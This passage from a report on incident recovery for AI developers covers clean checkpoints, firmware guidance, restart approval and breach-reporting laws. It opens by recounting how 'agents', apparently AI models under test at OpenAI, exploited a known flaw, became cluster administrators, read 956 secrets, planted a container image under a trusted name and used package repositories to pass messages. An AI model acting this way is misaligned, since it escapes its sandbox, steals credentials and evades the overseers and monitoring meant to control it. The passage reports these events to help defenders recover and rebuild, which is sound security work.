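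Agents then took over the underlying machine through a publicly known flaw, became cluster administrators and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store. Replacing 99% of them would leave about ten still working. Some of the 956 were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so responders also had to consider whether they could trust the tool they were using to look for intruders.

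A rebuild could have installed the agents' software. Earlier in July, agents had put their own container image in the package server's cache under a trusted image's name. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' image instead. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran it. Operators can avoid this by requesting images by hash instead of by name.

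The second clean-up was much broader. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six containers that the agents had created, and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. It later removed the package server from the test environment. OpenAI doesn't give an end date for the rebuild. The independent review by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July, so the account of the renewed compromise comes only from OpenAI.

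### Choosing a clean checkpoint

A company that trains its own models also has to decide which saved copy of the weights to go back to. The choice depends on when the intruder could first change the training data, the training code or the weights, which may be later than the date of entry. If an intruder entered on 1 March but could not reach the training system until 9 March, the training done between those dates is probably sound.

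The date on a checkpoint proves little, because an intruder who can write to the checkpoint store can alter old files as well as new ones. A checkpoint from February, for example, can be trusted only if its hash matches one that the team recorded in February and kept out of the intruder's reach. The same applies to the other files needed to resume training, such as the record of which data the model has already processed.

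The team often can't date the intrusion exactly. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be clean, but resuming from it discards more work. Suppose the team discovers an intrusion on 20 March, and the earliest trace it finds dates from 10 March. A day of training costs $1 million. Resuming from a tampered checkpoint would eventually cost $100 million, because the company would have to withdraw the model and start again. The probabilities below are the team's estimates, and all the figures are invented.

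| Checkpoint | Chance the intruder had already tampered | Cost of lost training | Expected cost of tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 40% | $11 million | $40 million | $51 million |
| 5 March | 15% | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| 1 March | 5% | $19 million | $5 million | $24 million |
| 15 February | 1% | $33 million | $1 million | $34 million |

The best choice is 1 March, even though the team has no evidence that the intruder was there before 10 March. If a tampered model would cost $1 billion, the best choice becomes 15 February, with a total of $43 million. The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. They depend mostly on how far back the logs go, and a team whose logs begin on 10 March has little basis for estimating any of them.

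Good records of the training data can narrow the choice of checkpoint. A large dataset usually consists of thousands of files, and the training system can log which file it reads at each step. Suppose the team checks every file's hash against an old list and finds that 37 files have changed. If training first read one of them at step 42,000, the changes can't have affected a checkpoint saved at step 41,000. The team can restore the 37 files and resume training from that checkpoint. This works only if the old hashes and the training log are trustworthy, and if the intruder changed nothing except the data.

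Documents that arrived during the intrusion have no earlier hash to compare with, so the team can either collect them again from their original sources or leave them out. If the model looks up documents while answering, the team also has to rebuild the search index from the cleaned collection, since the old index may still contain the removed text.

If the team can't show that any checkpoint is clean, the only sound choice is to retrain from the beginning. This happens if the intruder had been able to alter the data or code since training began, if the team deleted the early checkpoints, or if nobody recorded their hashes in a safe place. Training the suspect model further on clean data isn't an adequate substitute, because nobody can reliably confirm that a backdoor is gone.

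Many intrusions don't require retraining the model from scratch. Stealing the weights doesn't alter them, so retraining would achieve nothing. If the intruder could reach only the final stage of training, the team can repeat that stage from the weights saved before it. An operator that uses another company's model can download it again and check the signature, provided the developer wasn't compromised. If retraining is necessary, the team has to rebuild the training cluster first, or the intruder could interfere with the new model as well.

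### What the published guidance covers

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of NIST Special Publication 800-193, covers the lowest level of a machine. Under the guidelines, devices should protect their firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that occur and restore a sound version. The guidelines apply to graphics processors, network and storage controllers and management processors as well as the main board, which matters on an AI server with many such devices. NIST published the final version in May 2018.

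Buyers need to check which level of compliance a vendor is claiming. According to the firmware company AMI, a "protected" platform meets the protection rules but may be unable to restore its firmware fully after an attack, a "recoverable" platform can detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" platform meets all the guidelines. An operator planning for eradication needs at least a recoverable platform. Regenscheid limits recovery to firmware and the critical data it depends on, so a machine can meet all the guidelines and still load a backdoored model.

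CoSAI's framework separates repairs to data, models, deployment settings and outputs. To repair data, for example, the team removes poisoned records and rebuilds the indexes made from them. CoSAI advises teams to try to reproduce the original attack before returning a system to service, then bring the system back in phases under closer monitoring. It also tells them to recreate or retrain models "from trusted baselines" and check them against performance and fairness thresholds. But it doesn't explain how to identify a trusted baseline if the team doesn't know when the intruder got in, and a backdoored model can meet both thresholds as long as nobody uses the trigger.

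The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how AI companies and their customers can voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities with the government and each other. This can help a recovering company find a flaw or stolen credential it had missed, as happened when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings. The playbook does not cover the technical work of rebuilding.

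| Guidance | Most useful for | What the operator must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-193 | Choosing hardware that can restore its own firmware | How to recover the operating system, credentials and models |
| CoSAI's framework | Planning repairs to an AI system and its staged return | Which checkpoint is clean, and who approves the restart |
| CISA's playbook | Sharing information with the government and other companies | How to remove the intruder and when to reconnect |

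None of the three gives a test for choosing between a rollback and retraining, so an operator that follows all of them must still make the most expensive decision of the recovery using its own judgement.

### Deciding to restart

Before an incident happens, a recovery plan should name the person who can approve a restart. In its general guide to recovering from cyberattacks, NIST already expected plans to state who has the authority to put them into effect, how staff will communicate and where the organisation stores its off-site data, according to Route Fifty's *NIST finalizes cyberattack recovery guidance* (2017).

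AI companies seem to have decided more clearly who stops a system than who restarts it. CoSAI's sample division of duties covers taking a model offline but not bringing it back, although the framework calls for leadership approval at important stages of recovery. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would clarify who approves restoration. Its new rule for stopping tests is already specific. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A restart rule should likewise keep a service off until someone has shown that it's safe.

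The person who answers for the service's revenue or research schedule is a poor choice of approver, at least alone. A better arrangement is for the incident commander to propose the restart and for a security leader outside the affected team to approve it. They could ask for the following evidence:

- The team knows how the intruder got in, has closed that route and has failed to repeat the attack.
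- Every service has rejected the old credentials and signing keys in a test. A record that someone revoked them isn't enough.
- The rebuilt machines pass attestation against an updated list of approved software.
- The weights, settings and container images match hashes stored outside the intruder's reach.
- A staged alarm reaches the person on call, including at a weekend.

Sometimes the team never finds out how the intruder got in. It can compensate by rebuilding more of the system, replacing more credentials and restoring fewer connections, but the approver should record that the cause is unknown and explicitly accept that risk.

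A quiet period after the rebuild is also evidence that the intruder is gone, though weaker than it seems. Suppose an intruder who is still inside has a 20% chance of doing something detectable each day. There is then a 21% chance (0.8^7) that they go a week without being detected. If the approver thought there was a 20% chance that the intruder remained, a quiet week would reduce it to about 5%. But a quiet week is no evidence against an intruder who has a copied key and is waiting to use it. At OpenAI, six days passed between the theft of the signing key and its use by other agents. Testing whether old keys still work is quicker and more reliable than waiting.

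Restarting in stages limits the harm a mistake can do. The operator can first serve its own staff, then a small share of users, with tools and outside connections still off. OpenAI now decides what can resume model by model and workload by workload, with conditions on the network, the instructions given to the model, monitoring and review. It didn't automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber tests. It also found it hard to be sure that everything had stopped. By 23 July it had reports that all workloads using the affected family of models were off, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint.

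### Duties to report

The law may require a company to report an intrusion long before recovery is complete. Several laws can apply to one incident, each with its own definition and clock:

| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
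| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| EU network security law (NIS2), which covers cloud and data-centre providers among others | A significant incident | An early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
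| New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

The legal definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. California's law counts unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most valuable model without injuring anyone, the company would not have to report the theft to the state under that provision, whereas a developer that follows the EU code would have to report it within five days.

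Ordinary breach laws often apply even when the AI laws don't, because prompts and logs contain personal information. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach-notification laws, and that health care, finance and critical infrastructure have further rules. It advises companies to involve lawyers. They should do this before an incident, because a 24-hour deadline leaves little time to work out which rules apply.

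Because of these deadlines, a team may have to file its first report while it is still rebuilding and doesn't yet know the cause. The report should separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects, and the company should correct it promptly if the explanation changes. Microsoft failed to correct its explanation promptly after the 2023 email intrusion. Later reports will also draw on the evidence the team copied during quarantine.
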